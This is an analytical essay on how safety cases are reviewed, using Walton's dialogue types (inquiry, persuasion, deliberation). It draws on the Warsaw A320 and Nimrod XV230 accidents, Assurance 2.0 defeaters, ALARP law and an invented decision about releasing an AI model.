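An inquiry needs a statement to investigate, and nobody may have thought of the one that matters. In September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm, and its computer-controlled brakes did not work for about nine seconds. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, hit an earth bank and caught fire. Yuan and Kelly (2011), in *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, explain that a safety feature blocked braking until both wheels were down, because braking in the air can be dangerous. Crosswinds had tilted the aircraft, and it landed on one wheel. They attribute the accident to an undiscovered hazard, which led to an error in the specification. An inquiry into whether the braking software met its specification might have correctly proved that it did and still missed the hazard.

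Discovery dialogue is better suited to such cases because its participants start without a statement to prove and so have no global burden of proof. In McBurney and Parsons's model, as Walton describes it, participants discuss their purpose, share what they know and work out its consequences. They compare those consequences by criteria such as novelty, importance, cost and benefit. They may also propose tests to run outside the conversation. They can take the stages in any order and repeat them, and they do not have to agree at the end.

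Reviewers searching for unknown hazards might ask, "What else could go wrong when this aircraft lands?" A colleague who suggests a landing on one wheel is offering an idea and has not committed herself to proving anything. The group can then begin an inquiry into a definite statement, such as "the brakes will work if only one wheel touches down". Walton describes a similar shift from discovery to inquiry as characteristic of scientific research.

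Safety cases complicate this division because they usually claim that the list of hazards is complete. That is a fixed statement, so people can inquire into it from the start. Finding one new hazard disproves the claim, but it remains unproven however many meetings find none. A reviewer can reasonably ask for evidence about the search, such as who took part and which methods they used, though this cannot show directly that nothing is missing. A review therefore needs both discovery, to find unknown hazards, and inquiry, to decide how far to trust the list.

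### Trying to show that the system is unsafe

The call to keep trying to refute a safety case comes from clause 9.5.6 of UK Defence Standard 00-56 (2004), which Yuan and Kelly quote. The clause defines counter-evidence as evidence that could undermine an already accepted argument, and it covers searching for, recording, analysing and acting on such evidence.

Inquirers try to refute claims, as opponents do, but they want to know whether the refutation succeeds rather than hoping that it will. The clause also includes acting on the results, which only the people in charge of the system can do. The clause suits a relaxed inquiry better than a strict one, because a team that keeps attacking accepted arguments cannot also treat them as settled.

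Richard Hawkins turns this attitude into a procedure in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. His method has six stages:

1. Develop one level of the argument that the system's risks are under control.
2. Identify challenges to that level.
3. Decide how to address each challenge.
4. Make the necessary changes, then return to the first stage for the next level.
5. Obtain an independent review.
6. Monitor the system in use and update the case.

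The developers carry out the second stage themselves. They write down a claim to find out whether it holds, then look for reasons it might not. Hawkins wants them to focus on significant challenges and accepts that some levels of the argument may have none.

He illustrates the method with an insulin pump. The developers begin with the claim that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and their hazard log lists low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. They then raise several challenges to the claim. The pump as manufactured may differ from the design document, and users may modify it or use it in unplanned ways. The hazard log may also be incomplete, since it does not mention the allergic reactions that materials in earlier pumps caused.

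The developers reject the worry about modification because tests show the pump is tamper-proof. They add allergic reactions to the log and a matching claim to the argument. To support the claim that the log is complete, they describe how they searched for hazards, and they set up a way for users to report new ones. Some evidence, such as audits of how people use the pump, will exist only after it enters service. Hawkins advises keeping a record of challenges and answers so later readers can see which doubts the developers considered.

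The example also shows how hard it is to find every hazard. Yuan and Kelly reproduce a software engineering textbook's list of eight hazards for a similar insulin pump. The list includes electrical interference with other medical equipment and parts of the machine breaking off in the body, which Hawkins's log omits even after the developers have corrected it. His example is deliberately simple, so this is no criticism of the method, but finding one missing hazard gives little assurance that there are no others. Hawkins has not yet tried the method on more complex systems or with independent developers.

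His method combines inquiry with debate and persuasion. He describes the exchange of challenges and answers as a debate between opposing viewpoints, and the fifth stage brings in outsiders who may have to be persuaded. But in the earlier stages, the same developer may hold both viewpoints, and she succeeds when she finds a real flaw in her own argument.

### Defeaters in Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby made the search for doubts part of their approach to safety arguments. They call a reason to doubt some part of an argument a defeater. A defeater can be rebutting or undercutting, like Olga's and Paul's objections in the argument about the car. A completed case has to record both the argument for safety and the defeaters that its developers have dealt with.

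In *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024) describe a method in which anyone with a doubt attaches it to the part of the argument it concerns, even if the doubt is as vague as "I think there's something missing here". Their software then treats that part as unsupported, along with everything that depends on it, up to the main claim. The case remains open until someone investigates the doubt. If the doubt proves justified, the developers have to change the argument, and perhaps the system. If it proves mistaken, they can keep it as a comment for later readers. They may also accept a doubt as a residual risk if they can justify judging it insignificant.

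Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who has installed a light. His argument that it works rests on the bulb, the switch and the wiring all being sound. Someone objects that this is not enough, because a part that works now may fail soon. The electrician can partly answer the objection by showing that the bulb is a long-lasting LED, but he has no such evidence for the switch or the wiring. The main claim therefore remains unsupported, and he has to revise it to state how long the light should last. The objector has found an omission in the original claim without showing that the light is faulty, so the exchange is partly one of discovery.

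Bloomfield and colleagues compare defeaters to attempts at falsification in science, and regard finding one as a contribution to the case. They want developers to generate doubts deliberately to guard against confirmation bias, and they allow evaluators to raise doubts to get an explanation, as people do in an inquiry. However, their report gives no systematic way to find defeaters, a task they liken to the search for hazards. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, consider the usual search unstructured and sort real examples into seven broad categories to help standardise it. Without a good search, a developer could fill a diagram with doubts that are easy to answer.

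A finished case in Assurance 2.0 has to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the judgement that it is sound. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* gives a more realistic version, in which the people judging the case cannot imagine any such information. Strict inquiry also aims to avoid reopening the question, but it relies on cumulativeness, a rule against taking statements back, whereas indefeasibility is a judgement that nobody will have reason to take them back. That judgement can be wrong, and Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it may rest on a hazard analysis, which nobody can ever declare perfect.

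They therefore measure confidence separately, as a probability. Doubt is one minus confidence, and by default the doubt in a claim is the sum of the doubts in the statements that support it:

doubt(C) = doubt(C₁) + doubt(C₂) + … + doubt(Cₙ)

The electrician's claim rests on three statements about the parts and a fourth statement that no other part matters. If he is 98 per cent confident in each, the total doubt is 4 × 2 per cent, or 8 per cent. Bloomfield and colleagues use such figures to decide where a case needs more work, but they do not treat high confidence as a substitute for soundness.

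*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the approach to an earlier sketch of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in the sketch is that monitoring detects every novel attack within a day. The evidence for this claim has a defeater, a doubt about timeliness, and the sketch leaves open whether the developer will remove it or accept it. If the doubt is significant and nobody can remove it, the case fails to establish its main claim. In Walton's terms, the inquiry would have ended without proof either way, since an unanswered doubt about monitoring does not show that attackers will succeed. The paper also notes that Bloomfield and Rushby do not say how much evidence is enough, so the participants have to set the standard of proof.

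### Hazard H73 on the Nimrod

The Nimrod safety case listed leakage from the fuel system as hazard H73 and classed it as "Improbable". In 2006, leaked fuel fed the fire that destroyed the aircraft XV230. At least for the leak itself, the failure was therefore in the inquiry that should have followed the hazard's discovery.

Yuan and Kelly reconstruct the reasoning from Haddon-Cave's review:

1. In-service data show that fuel leaks have occurred at a rate between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷.
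2. A rate in that range counts as "Improbable".
3. Therefore the potential for a fuel leak is "Improbable".

They do not give the unit of the rate. They call this pattern an argument from historical data and propose five questions for testing it. Is the source credible? Does it agree with other sources? Does the figure justify the label? Will the future resemble the past? Has anything changed since people gathered the data?

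The questions about sources would probably have done the most to expose the error. The incident database may not have captured every minor leak, and maintenance staff in the Nimrod Servicing Group estimated that fuel couplings leaked far more often than the generic data suggested. If they would have said so before the accident, they already had the knowledge needed to overturn the classification. Black and Hunter's model addresses this situation, in which the safety case team had the database, the maintenance staff had the experience, and combining what they knew would have led to a different conclusion.

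Asking what had changed would also have helped, because engineers had modified the Nimrod to allow refuelling in flight, and data from before a modification may be of little use in judging the aircraft after it. The other two questions are weaker. Whether a rate should be called "Improbable" depends partly on convention, and one can object to any argument from historical data, good or bad, that the future may differ from the past.

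Haddon-Cave wrote that safety cases should be about "managing risk, not assuming safety". Assuming safety could easily have defeated an inquiry into H73. Someone who already believes that an aircraft is safe expects leaks to be rare, so a low figure looks right and asking the maintenance staff seems unnecessary. They then treat the low figure as another reason to believe that the aircraft is safe, which is the circular reasoning that strict inquiry excludes.

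Carelessness may explain the Nimrod safety case's failure as much as the wrong goal does. Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and judged that proper skill, care and attention from its authors would have prevented the loss of XV230. A careless inquiry might have failed too, and a capable opponent in a persuasion dialogue could have asked all five questions. Yuan and Kelly matched the questions to Haddon-Cave's criticisms after the accident, so they have not shown that reviewers would have thought of them beforehand. The one practical difference is that an inquiry would have required the authors to ask themselves these questions and look for people who could answer them, without waiting for an opponent to ask.

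### Whether operators and reviewers can inquire together

Walton requires both sides of an inquiry to have the same role, but in a safety review their roles differ. The operator also has money and a reputation at stake, and may have decided long ago that the plant is safe. *Computer-assisted safety argument review* defines inquiry as collaboration among people none of whom knows the answer at the start. On that definition, an operator who is sure of the answer cannot take part. Yuan, Kelly and Xu nevertheless treated weak support for information-seeking or inquiry as a drawback in the models they considered.

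The best reply is that an inquiry depends on what people do, whatever they hope to find. Two scientists may favour different theories and still agree on an experiment, publish all the data and accept the result. A regulator could likewise require an operator to disclose unfavourable results and record its attempts to refute its own case. The two could then have different tasks and still share a goal, at least in the relaxed kind of inquiry. This answers the objection about roles but only part of the objection about stakes. A duty to disclose covers only existing test results, and an operator that fears a bad result may not run the test. The reviewer therefore needs to be able to ask for new tests as well as documents.

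The operator also holds most of the information. In principle this does not matter, because Black and Hunter's proof holds even if one agent begins with nearly all the relevant beliefs. An operator following their method would not have to open all its files, because their agents share only the beliefs that could affect the question, which protects privacy and saves time.

Black and Hunter's agents can work out whether a belief would change the tree, but in practice an engineer may not realise that a maintenance record bears on a claim about fire. Black and Hunter's guarantee also assumes that both agents contribute everything that matters. *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* calls honesty and exhaustiveness reasonable assumptions for participants with collaborative aims. These assumptions are less safe for a company that will lose money if the review concludes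 that the system is not safe. A reviewer can reduce her dependence on the company by speaking directly to the people who operate and repair the system.

A different problem is that operators modify their plants, use them in new ways and learn from failures, so reviewers cannot promise that their findings will last. But the cumulativeness requirement applies only until the closing stage of a particular inquiry. If the participants state which version of the system they are discussing and how people will use it, a later modification raises a new question without changing the answer to the old one. For example, the Nimrod before its refuelling modification and the Nimrod after it would be the subjects of separate inquiries.

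This does not help when the system stays the same and the evidence changes. If maintenance staff show that couplings on an unmodified aircraft leak more often than anyone thought, the earlier finding was wrong and somebody has to retract it. Black and Hunter cannot represent this within a single dialogue because their model keeps each agent's beliefs fixed throughout, though they hope to relax that restriction. Hawkins's sixth stage deals with it more directly. The developers trace which parts of the argument the new evidence affects, and either revise them or record why the case can stand as it is. He adds that the system's operation may have to be restricted or stopped while this work goes on. The participants then have to decide whether to keep the aircraft flying before they know whether it is safe.

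## Review as deliberation over deployment

Deliberation is a dialogue in which people try to decide together what to do, such as whether to keep an aircraft flying or release a new AI system. *Distinctive features of persuasion and deliberation dialogues* (Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton, 2013) uses a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to explain how deliberation differs from inquiry. Inquirers try to make their beliefs fit the world, whereas deliberators try to make the world fit what they collectively want.

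Deliberators start with a choice to make, and none is yet committed to an option. Walton, Atkinson and colleagues (2010) add in *Argumentation in the Framework of Deliberation Dialogue* that doing nothing counts as a course of action when it too would have significant consequences. A regulator who delays approving a replacement for an old reactor is keeping the old one running, whether or not anyone considers the delay a decision.

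### Eight stages of a release decision

McBurney, Hitchcock and Parsons (2007) present what they describe as the first formal framework for deliberation dialogues in *The eightfold way of deliberation dialogue*. The framework has eight stages, illustrated here with an invented example. A company has trained a general-purpose AI model. Its safety case supports use by vetted customers whose activity the company monitors. The reviewers doubt that the model would be safe if anyone could use it, because the monitoring has only run on a few hundred accounts. An executive, a product manager, a security engineer and the lead reviewer meet to decide what to do next.

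1. **Open.** Someone raises the governing question, which here is "what should we do with this model?"
2. **Inform.** The participants share facts and discuss their goals, their constraints and the criteria for judging options. The reviewer describes the limits of the monitoring, and the product manager mentions a promised delivery date.
3. **Propose.** Anyone may put forward an option. The group lists four: release the model to everyone, release it to vetted customers only, delay for six months to test the monitoring, or redesign the model to remove its most dangerous ability.
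4. **Consider.** Anyone may comment on any option. The engineer points out that vetting achieves little if customers can resell their access.
5. **Revise.** The participants change the options, goals or constraints in response, and check facts. The restricted release now includes a ban on resale.
6. **Recommend.** A participant recommends that the group accept or reject an option.
7. **Confirm.** The others agree or refuse. McBurney and colleagues require unanimity, though a group could adopt another voting rule.
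8. **Close.** The group has an answer and the dialogue ends.

In a deliberation, a reviewer can propose a different course of action as an option that the group has to consider like any other, whereas in SARM, the persuasion-based review model, she could suggest one only in a comment. If the company brings a safety case only for restricted release, the group has little basis for comparing that option with delay or redesign. Four complete safety cases would be expensive, but a short account of each option's main risks might be enough to rule out some of the options.

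*Burdens of Proposing* (Godden and Wells, 2022) points out a weakness in the voting procedure. The group adopts the first recommendation that everyone approves, even if everyone would have preferred another that nobody had yet recommended. If the executive quickly recommends restricted release, the others may accept it as tolerable even though everyone, including the executive, would rather redesign the model. They can avoid this only by comparing the options at the "consider" stage.

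The list of options can also change during the discussion. In *Dialectical Models of Deliberation, Problem Solving and Decision Making*, Walton, Toniolo and Norman imagine two people choosing between chocolate and vanilla ice cream when the shop's owner brings out a tub of cherry. They argue that a model of deliberation should let participants add and remove options as circumstances change, whereas in persuasion the issue stays fixed to keep the arguers on topic. They also mention the black-and-white fallacy of reducing a range of options to a yes-or-no question. A safety review that can end only in approval or refusal makes that mistake more likely. The security engineer might realise halfway through the meeting that the company could release the model without the feature that lets it run programs, which would be a fifth option and possibly the best.

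This flexibility is awkward for safety cases, because a safety case covers a stated use in a stated environment. When the group revises an option, some of the evidence may no longer apply. If the product manager gets the ban on resale dropped at the "revise" stage, the group is about to confirm a plan that the reviewers haven't examined, and they need to review it before anyone votes.

### Deliberating and persuading someone to act

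An executive who is already determined to get a restricted release and tries to win over the reviewer is engaged in persuasion, even though the discussion is about what to do. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton illustrate the difference between persuasion and deliberation with two versions of a conversation in which Harry, Jane and George choose a restaurant. Each person's preferences are the same in both versions.

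In the persuasion version, Harry wants to go to the Thai Palace. Jane will accept any restaurant with good, healthy food, and George wants good food at the lowest cost. Harry tells Jane that Thai food contains lots of vegetables. George objects that they would need a taxi, at about ten dollars each, and Harry replies that the evening would still cost no more than one at La Zingara, the Italian restaurant. Jane and George give in, and they all go to the Thai Palace. In the deliberation version, the three mention things that might matter, such as wine, atmosphere, good food and distance, and see which ones the others take up. Nobody argues for a particular restaurant. La Zingara and the Thai Palace both do well, and they choose La Zingara because it is closer.

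The outcome differs because participants in persuasion and deliberation judge the restaurants by different rules. A person being persuaded has a private decision rule and is entitled to see it satisfied. Deliberators build a shared rule as they go. Each may suggest criteria, but nobody can normally insist on one, so Harry's preference for Thai food drops out because neither of the others endorses it. Essential criteria are an exception. If one member has a train to catch and can defend the claim that quick service is essential for her, the others must adopt it as a criterion or give up on eating together.

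In the release example, a reviewer whom the executive has to persuade can withhold her agreement until the monitoring meets her own standard. If they are deliberating, she has to get the group to adopt that standard, and the group will weigh it against the product manager's delivery date unless she can show that it is essential. Deliberation therefore gives a reviewer more say over the options and less power to block them. Safety reviewers who are invited to "join the conversation about release" should find out whether the company is giving them more say or taking away their veto.

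People use the same kinds of move in both types of dialogue. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton specify what must be true before a speaker can make each move and what the speaker is committed to afterwards. Some of these conditions apply in any dialogue, and others depend on the type.

| Move | In any dialogue | In persuasion about an action | In deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | The speaker can support the statement, nobody is yet committed to it, and the speaker becomes committed to it | If the person being persuaded makes it, she reveals a feature that her own rule requires | The speaker offers the feature as a criterion for the group's rule |
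| Question | The speaker cannot establish the answer, and nobody is committed to it | If the person being persuaded asks, she reveals a feature that her own rule requires | The speaker offers the feature as a criterion, perhaps without knowing of an option that has it |
| Concede | Someone else is committed to the statement, and the speaker is not committed to its opposite | The person being persuaded accepts the statement and confirms that the feature matters to her | The feature becomes part of the group's rule |
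| Since (giving a reason) | The speaker is committed to the conclusion, and the reason is one that should commit the questioner | The reason has to work for the person being persuaded, and the persuader's real reason may be different | The criterion must already have come from someone else, and it now becomes part of the group's rule |

Suppose the reviewer says, "The monitoring has been tested on only a few hundred accounts." In a persuasion dialogue, she means that she will reject any option that relies on untested monitoring, whereas in a deliberation she is only suggesting that the group should care about testing. If the executive thinks they are deliberating and she thinks he is trying to persuade her, he may be surprised when she votes against every option on the list.

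Kirchev, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2019), in *Demonstrating the Distinctions Between Persuasion and Deliberation Dialogues*, turned the restaurant example into a computer program called Diners' Discourse. It displays the two conversations side by side and shows what each participant is committed to after every move. Writing the program exposed two faults in the original conditions. First, a speaker could make claims only about restaurants she found acceptable, so nobody could object to a bad one. Kirchev and colleagues relaxed that condition and added a move called "counterclaim". Second, participants in a deliberation could not give a reason for something they had said without changing the group's rule. Kirchev and colleagues created a separate move, "concede-since", for adding a criterion to the rule. The first fault would have been severe in a safety review, because much of a reviewer's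 work is objecting to options.

The program passed all 125 of its unit tests, which check whether it enforces the conditions and updates the commitments correctly. But Kirchev and colleagues wrote the sequence of moves in advance, and users can change only details such as the names and cuisines. The program shows that a computer can run the revised conditions, but it gives no evidence that people in meetings understand one another this way.

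Godden and Wells think that theorists exaggerate the contrast between persuasion and deliberation. People who argue over a claim also share an interest in accepting only reasonable views, and a deliberation can be fiercely competitive. The only difference they consider important for the burden of proof is whether anyone arrives with a position to defend. By that test, most formal submissions of a safety case begin as persuasion, because a company that asks for permission to operate a plant has already decided that it wants to.

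### Reviewers who cannot take the decision

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton also looked at a list of topics from Debatepedia, a debating website. The topics all concern actions, such as whether colleges should ban fraternities. Atkinson and her colleagues classify these debates as persuasion about an action. They think it would be wrong to call them deliberations, despite the resemblance, because the debaters have no power to put their conclusions into effect.

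An independent assessor who tells a company's board to delay a release is in a similar position, because she cannot delay it herself. She and the proponent each try to persuade the board, which deliberates unless its members have already made up their minds. A regulator who can refuse permission, by contrast, can deliberate with colleagues over whether to grant it.

The test needs qualifying, because advisers can deliberate over what to advise even when someone else decides on the release. For example, if three assessors must send the board a single recommendation, they can deliberate over what to recommend because they decide that themselves.

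### Whether a proposal carries a burden of proof

In 2010, Walton and colleagues wrote that deliberation appeared to have no burden of proof comparable to the one in persuasion, and that nobody had yet studied the matter. Godden and Wells report that by 2019 Walton flatly asserted that deliberation has none. They find two arguments behind this view.

Deliberators start with a question and no claim, so there is nothing for a global burden of proof to apply to. Godden and Wells accept this.

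They reject the other argument, that proposing an option commits nobody to anything. On this view, a product manager who says "we could release it to vetted customers" has only suggested an idea, which anyone may argue for or against. In 2016, Walton, Toniolo and Norman concluded that a participant who cannot defend a proposal need not withdraw it, since new information may make it defensible or every alternative may fail. Walton does recognise a burden once somebody champions an option, but he holds that the participants have then shifted to a persuasion dialogue embedded in the deliberation.

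Godden and Wells reply by separating proposals from recommendations. A proposal puts an option forward for consideration, and a recommendation says that it is the option to take. They write the two burdens as triples, giving the person who bears the burden, what that person has put forward, and what he or she must show if challenged:

- proposing: ⟨P, Φi, ◇Φ⟩
- recommending: ⟨R, Φ!, □Φ⟩

Here Φ is the option, ◇Φ means that the group can or may take it, and □Φ means that the group ought to. The symbol ◇ covers four kinds of possibility. Applied to "release with restrictions", they raise these questions:

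- **Worldly possibility.** Can anyone restrict access to the model at all? If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, anyone can run a copy.
- **Deontic possibility.** Do the law and the company's contracts permit it to turn customers away?
- **Instrumental possibility.** Would the restrictions serve the group's goal, for example by reducing serious misuse?
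- **Practical possibility.** Does the company have the staff and time to vet applicants?

A product manager who only proposes restricted release has to answer these questions if someone asks them. If he recommends it, he has the same obligation, because it makes no sense to say "we ought to do this, but we can't". He also has to explain why the company should choose restricted release over delay or redesign.

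Their evidence is another conversation about dinner. David suggests the faculty club, and Peter objects that it admits only members and that some of the group are students. Matt says he is a member and can sign the students in. The club remains an option, but David was careless to suggest it without an answer to an obvious objection. Jean suggests an Italian restaurant "if it weren't so far away", and Peter turns out to have a minivan. Even without the minivan, Jean would have done nothing wrong, because she had acknowledged the distance. One can therefore criticise a person for making a proposal without criticising the proposal itself.

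Jean's way of speaking would be useful in a safety meeting. A junior engineer may have a good idea but no way to check whether the company can afford it, and a strict burden of proof might keep her quiet. Speaking as Jean does, she can say, "If we could vet customers quickly enough, we could release it to them," and leave the vetting question to someone who knows about it.

Walton could answer that the dialogue shifts to persuasion as soon as anyone asks whether restricted release is possible, so deliberation itself remains free of burdens. Godden and Wells regard this as relabelling, since the proposer still has to answer after the shift. They are right about that, but the two views differ in practice over when a proposal is withdrawn. Suppose nobody at the meeting can explain how the company would vet its customers. Godden and Wells would drop restricted release from consideration until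 someone can. Walton would keep it as an option, and the group might adopt it if the other options failed. That danger is limited for a new AI model, because the company can nearly always keep the model unreleased. It is greater when stopping is also hazardous, as it may be for a power station that supplies a hospital.

Godden and Wells let the deliberators decide what counts as a satisfactory answer. This is reasonable for a group deciding on dinner, but a group eager to release a product may be easily satisfied. A safety review needs a standard of proof that the participants cannot relax during the meeting.

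### The presumption that a system is unsafe

Buhl and colleagues assume that an AI system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. This rule seems at first to fit deliberation badly, because it settles in advance which claim needs proof and who must prove it. It also conflicts with the standard that Walton suggested in 2019, which resembles the preponderance of evidence in civil law. According to Godden and Wells, he held that deliberators should select the best proposal even if it is only marginally better than the others. Under this standard, a group that compares only forms of release will choose the least dangerous one, even if all of them are too dangerous.

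The distinction between essential and desirable criteria offers a solution. Atkinson, Bench-Capon and Walton require any acceptable option to meet all the essential criteria, and use the desirable ones to choose among the options that remain. The group could make "safe enough" an essential criterion and require the company to prove it separately for each form of release. In the example, release to everyone fails because nobody has tested the monitoring at that scale. Restricted release passes if the reviewers accept the safety case. The group can then compare restricted release with delay and redesign on cost, usefulness and delivery date, about which a safety reviewer has no special authority. This extends their model, which they developed for choosing restaurants, not for reviewing safety cases.

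It is sensible to decide whether each option is safe enough by persuasion or inquiry, and to choose among the safe options by deliberation. But presuming that a new system is unsafe gives less guidance when the existing one is dangerous too. A railway may have old signals that are failing and new ones whose safety case is incomplete. If the reviewers presume only the new signals to be unsafe, the railway keeps the old ones by default, although nobody has shown that they are safer. The reviewers should ask for evidence on both.

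### As low as reasonably practicable

British health and safety law complicates this division because what counts as "safe enough" depends partly on which precautions are reasonably practicable, not simply on a fixed threshold. The law requires employers to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call making it "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may leave out a precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

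A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose a second cooling pump would cut the annual chance of an accident from 4 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 for the remaining twenty years of a plant's life, and that the operator values the harm from an accident at £200 million. The risk that the pump removes is then worth

(0.0004 − 0.0001) × 20 × £200 million = £1.2 million.

If the pump costs £1 million, the operator should fit it. If it costs £2 million, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it, but the operator would have trouble calling the cost grossly disproportionate. At £60 million, fifty times the benefit, the operator has a good argument for leaving it out. No single ratio marks where disproportion becomes gross, so there is much to argue about between £2 million and £60 million.

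Answering an ALARP question requires comparing courses of action, so it looks like a subject for deliberation. A reviewer who asks "why not fit a second pump?" is asking the operator to explain why it preferred its choice to an alternative, which Godden and Wells say a recommender must do. Yet the law also assigns a burden of proof. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, a defendant accused of failing in an ALARP duty must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

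Godden and Wells, by contrast, would expect the reviewer who proposes the pump to show, if challenged, that the operator has the space and money for it. In a prosecution, the defendant has to show that the precaution was not reasonably practicable. The legal rule is a better guide for safety review, since the operator knows its own buildings and accounts and the reviewer may not. The reviewer should still have to say how the pump would reduce the risk, or the operator could spend years answering idle suggestions.

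Walton's account can accommodate much of this if we separate choosing an option from defending the choice. When the operator's engineers first ask whether to fit a second pump, enlarge the water tank or move the existing pump uphill, they can deliberate with no position to defend. By the time the operator submits a safety case claiming that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, it has committed itself to an answer and has to persuade the regulator. A regulator who wants to influence the choice therefore does better to join the discussion early.

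Walton and colleagues object to letting an expected-utility calculation settle what to do, partly because people are bad at putting numbers on what they care about, such as the £200 million in the example, and partly because some risks are too great to run for a small benefit, however unlikely the harm. They prefer to set out the arguments for and against each option, together with the values behind them. They illustrate this with a town meeting about no-fault car insurance, which supporters say would make premiums affordable and opponents say would be unfair to good drivers. A third proposal, to encourage competition between insurers, promises lower premiums without the unfairness, and a calculation comparing only the two original options would not have produced it.

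### What competitors might do

Once people are deliberating, they can bring in facts that have nothing to do with the system. Suppose the executive says that a rival will soon release a similar model with weaker safeguards, and that if the company delays, customers will switch to the rival and misuse will increase. This is relevant to what the company should do, but not to whether its own model is safe enough under the stated restrictions.

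There are serious reasons to listen to him. If delay would lead to more harm, a group that refused to consider the rival would be choosing the more harmful option in the name of safety. The company might also lose the income that pays for its safety research, and with it any influence over how others behave.

The argument is also convenient for a company that wants to release its product. Walton and colleagues list questions for testing any argument from consequences: how likely the consequences are, what evidence supports them, and whether there are opposing consequences. The executive may know little about the rival's safeguards or timetable, and releasing the model might make the rival hurry. The rival's executives can use the same argument, and both companies might then release systems that neither would have released alone. Deliberators are supposed to take account of everyone the decision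 affects, but the people whom misuse would harm are not at the meeting.

The argument is least harmful when the group uses it to choose between options that have already met the safety standard, such as restricted release and redesign. If the executive uses it to excuse an option that has failed, he has replaced the standard "safe enough" with "safer than the rival's". The reviewer should then be able to report that the option failed, so that whoever approves the release must take responsibility for overriding her.

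## Which challenges each type allows

The executive's remark about a rival was relevant to what the company should do, but not to whether its own model was safe. Whether other challenges are allowed can also depend on the type of dialogue. Some are allowed in all three types, but who has to answer them and what settles them vary by type.

The table compares eight challenges a reviewer might raise. Persuasion and inquiry here concern the claim that a system is safe enough, while deliberation concerns what to do with the system. The entries are inferences from the definitions of the three types, not findings about how reviewers behave.

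| Challenge | Persuasion about the safety claim | Inquiry into the safety claim | Deliberation over what to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare "why?" | In order. The proponent gives a reason or withdraws. The reviewer's acceptance settles it. | In order. Anyone who can find a reason answers. The evidence settles it. | In order before the recommendation. Whoever made the statement or proposal answers. The group judges the answer. |
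| Request for data | In order. The proponent answers, and may be selective unless a rule requires disclosure. The reviewer decides whether she has seen enough. | In order. Whoever holds the data shares it, or the participants collect it. Full disclosure settles it. | In order if the data could change the choice. Whoever holds the data answers. The group decides when it knows enough. |
| Counter-evidence | In order from the reviewer, who has to support it. The proponent then rebuts it or withdraws. The reviewer's acceptance settles it. | In order from anyone, including the proponent. Everyone investigates. The whole body of evidence settles it. | In order if it affects the choice. Supporters of the option answer. A comparison of the options settles it. |
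| Charge of inconsistency | In order against a party's own commitments. That party answers. Withdrawing one commitment or reconciling them settles it. | In order against any statements in the inquiry. Everyone answers. Finding out which statement is false settles it. | In order. The group answers. Checking settles a conflict of facts, and a compromise settles a conflict of goals. |
| Unlisted hazard | In order if the claim covers all hazards. The reviewer explains how it could arise, and the proponent answers. The reviewer's acceptance settles it. | In order. Everyone investigates. Evidence that the hazard is unreal, or under control, settles it. | In order. The group answers. Investigating the hazard or changing the option to avoid it settles it. |
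| Charge of bias | In order where the argument relies on someone's word. The party relying on it answers. Independent support settles it. | In order as a reason to check. Everyone answers. Repeating the work independently settles it. | In order against advice and votes. The person concerned answers. Checking the advice or excluding the person settles it. |
| Costs of delay | Out of order. Nobody has to answer. | Out of order as evidence. Nobody has to answer. | In order. Whoever raises them supports them. The group weighs them against the risks. |
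| Better alternative | Out of order, unless the proponent claims that no better precaution is reasonably practicable. He then has to answer. | Out of order, with the same exception. Everyone then investigates. | In order. Whoever proposes it shows that it is possible. A comparison of the options settles it. |

### Asking for reasons and data

A reviewer who asks only "why?" commits to nothing. Godden and Wells add that in critical discussion, a form of persuasion dialogue with strict rules, the proponent must answer the question. They say he may not reply "why not?", because he could then avoid ever supporting his claim.

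Timing limits challenges more in deliberation. In the eight-stage model by McBurney and colleagues, participants can ask for a justification only while they are sharing facts or considering options. The speaker must then retract the statement or defend it in a short persuasion dialogue within the deliberation. At the "recommend" stage, participants can propose that the group adopt an option and vote on it, but they cannot demand reasons. If a reviewer spots a problem only when she hears the final recommendation, she can vote against it, but nobody has to answer her objection. This is a poor rule for a safety meeting, and a sensible chair would take the group back to considering options.

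All three types of dialogue allow requests for data, but the consequences of refusing differ. In persuasion, a developer who withholds maintenance records may fail to convince the reviewer, though a lenient reviewer may accept the case anyway. In an inquiry, a developer who withholds them has stopped cooperating. In deliberation, the group itself may refuse the request. It has no reason to spend a month collecting the records if it would make the same choice whatever they contained.

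### Evidence against the claim

One example in Yuan and Kelly uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to its possible causes. The tree gives a failure probability of 0.00013, and the engineers conclude that the true figure is below 0.001. Yuan and Kelly advise reviewers to ask whether historical evidence supports such a result. A reviewer might have records of similar systems that suggest a probability of about 0.002, which is above the engineers' limit.

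In persuasion, she has to show that the records are relevant. If the developer replies that the other systems were badly maintained and she accepts this, he has dealt with her challenge. In an inquiry, the participants would want to know why the two figures differ by a factor of fifteen, even if the records had faults. The questions Yuan and Kelly suggest for fault trees would help them. The tree may omit a cause, or it may treat two causes as independent when a single event, such as a power cut, can trigger both.

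Deliberators may not need to know which figure is right. If the only alternative fails once in fifty demands, the new system is better on either figure, and they can choose it without resolving the disagreement. Counter-evidence that would keep an inquiry open for months can therefore be irrelevant to a deliberation. Because this suits people in a hurry, the reviewer should make sure that the group has considered every alternative.

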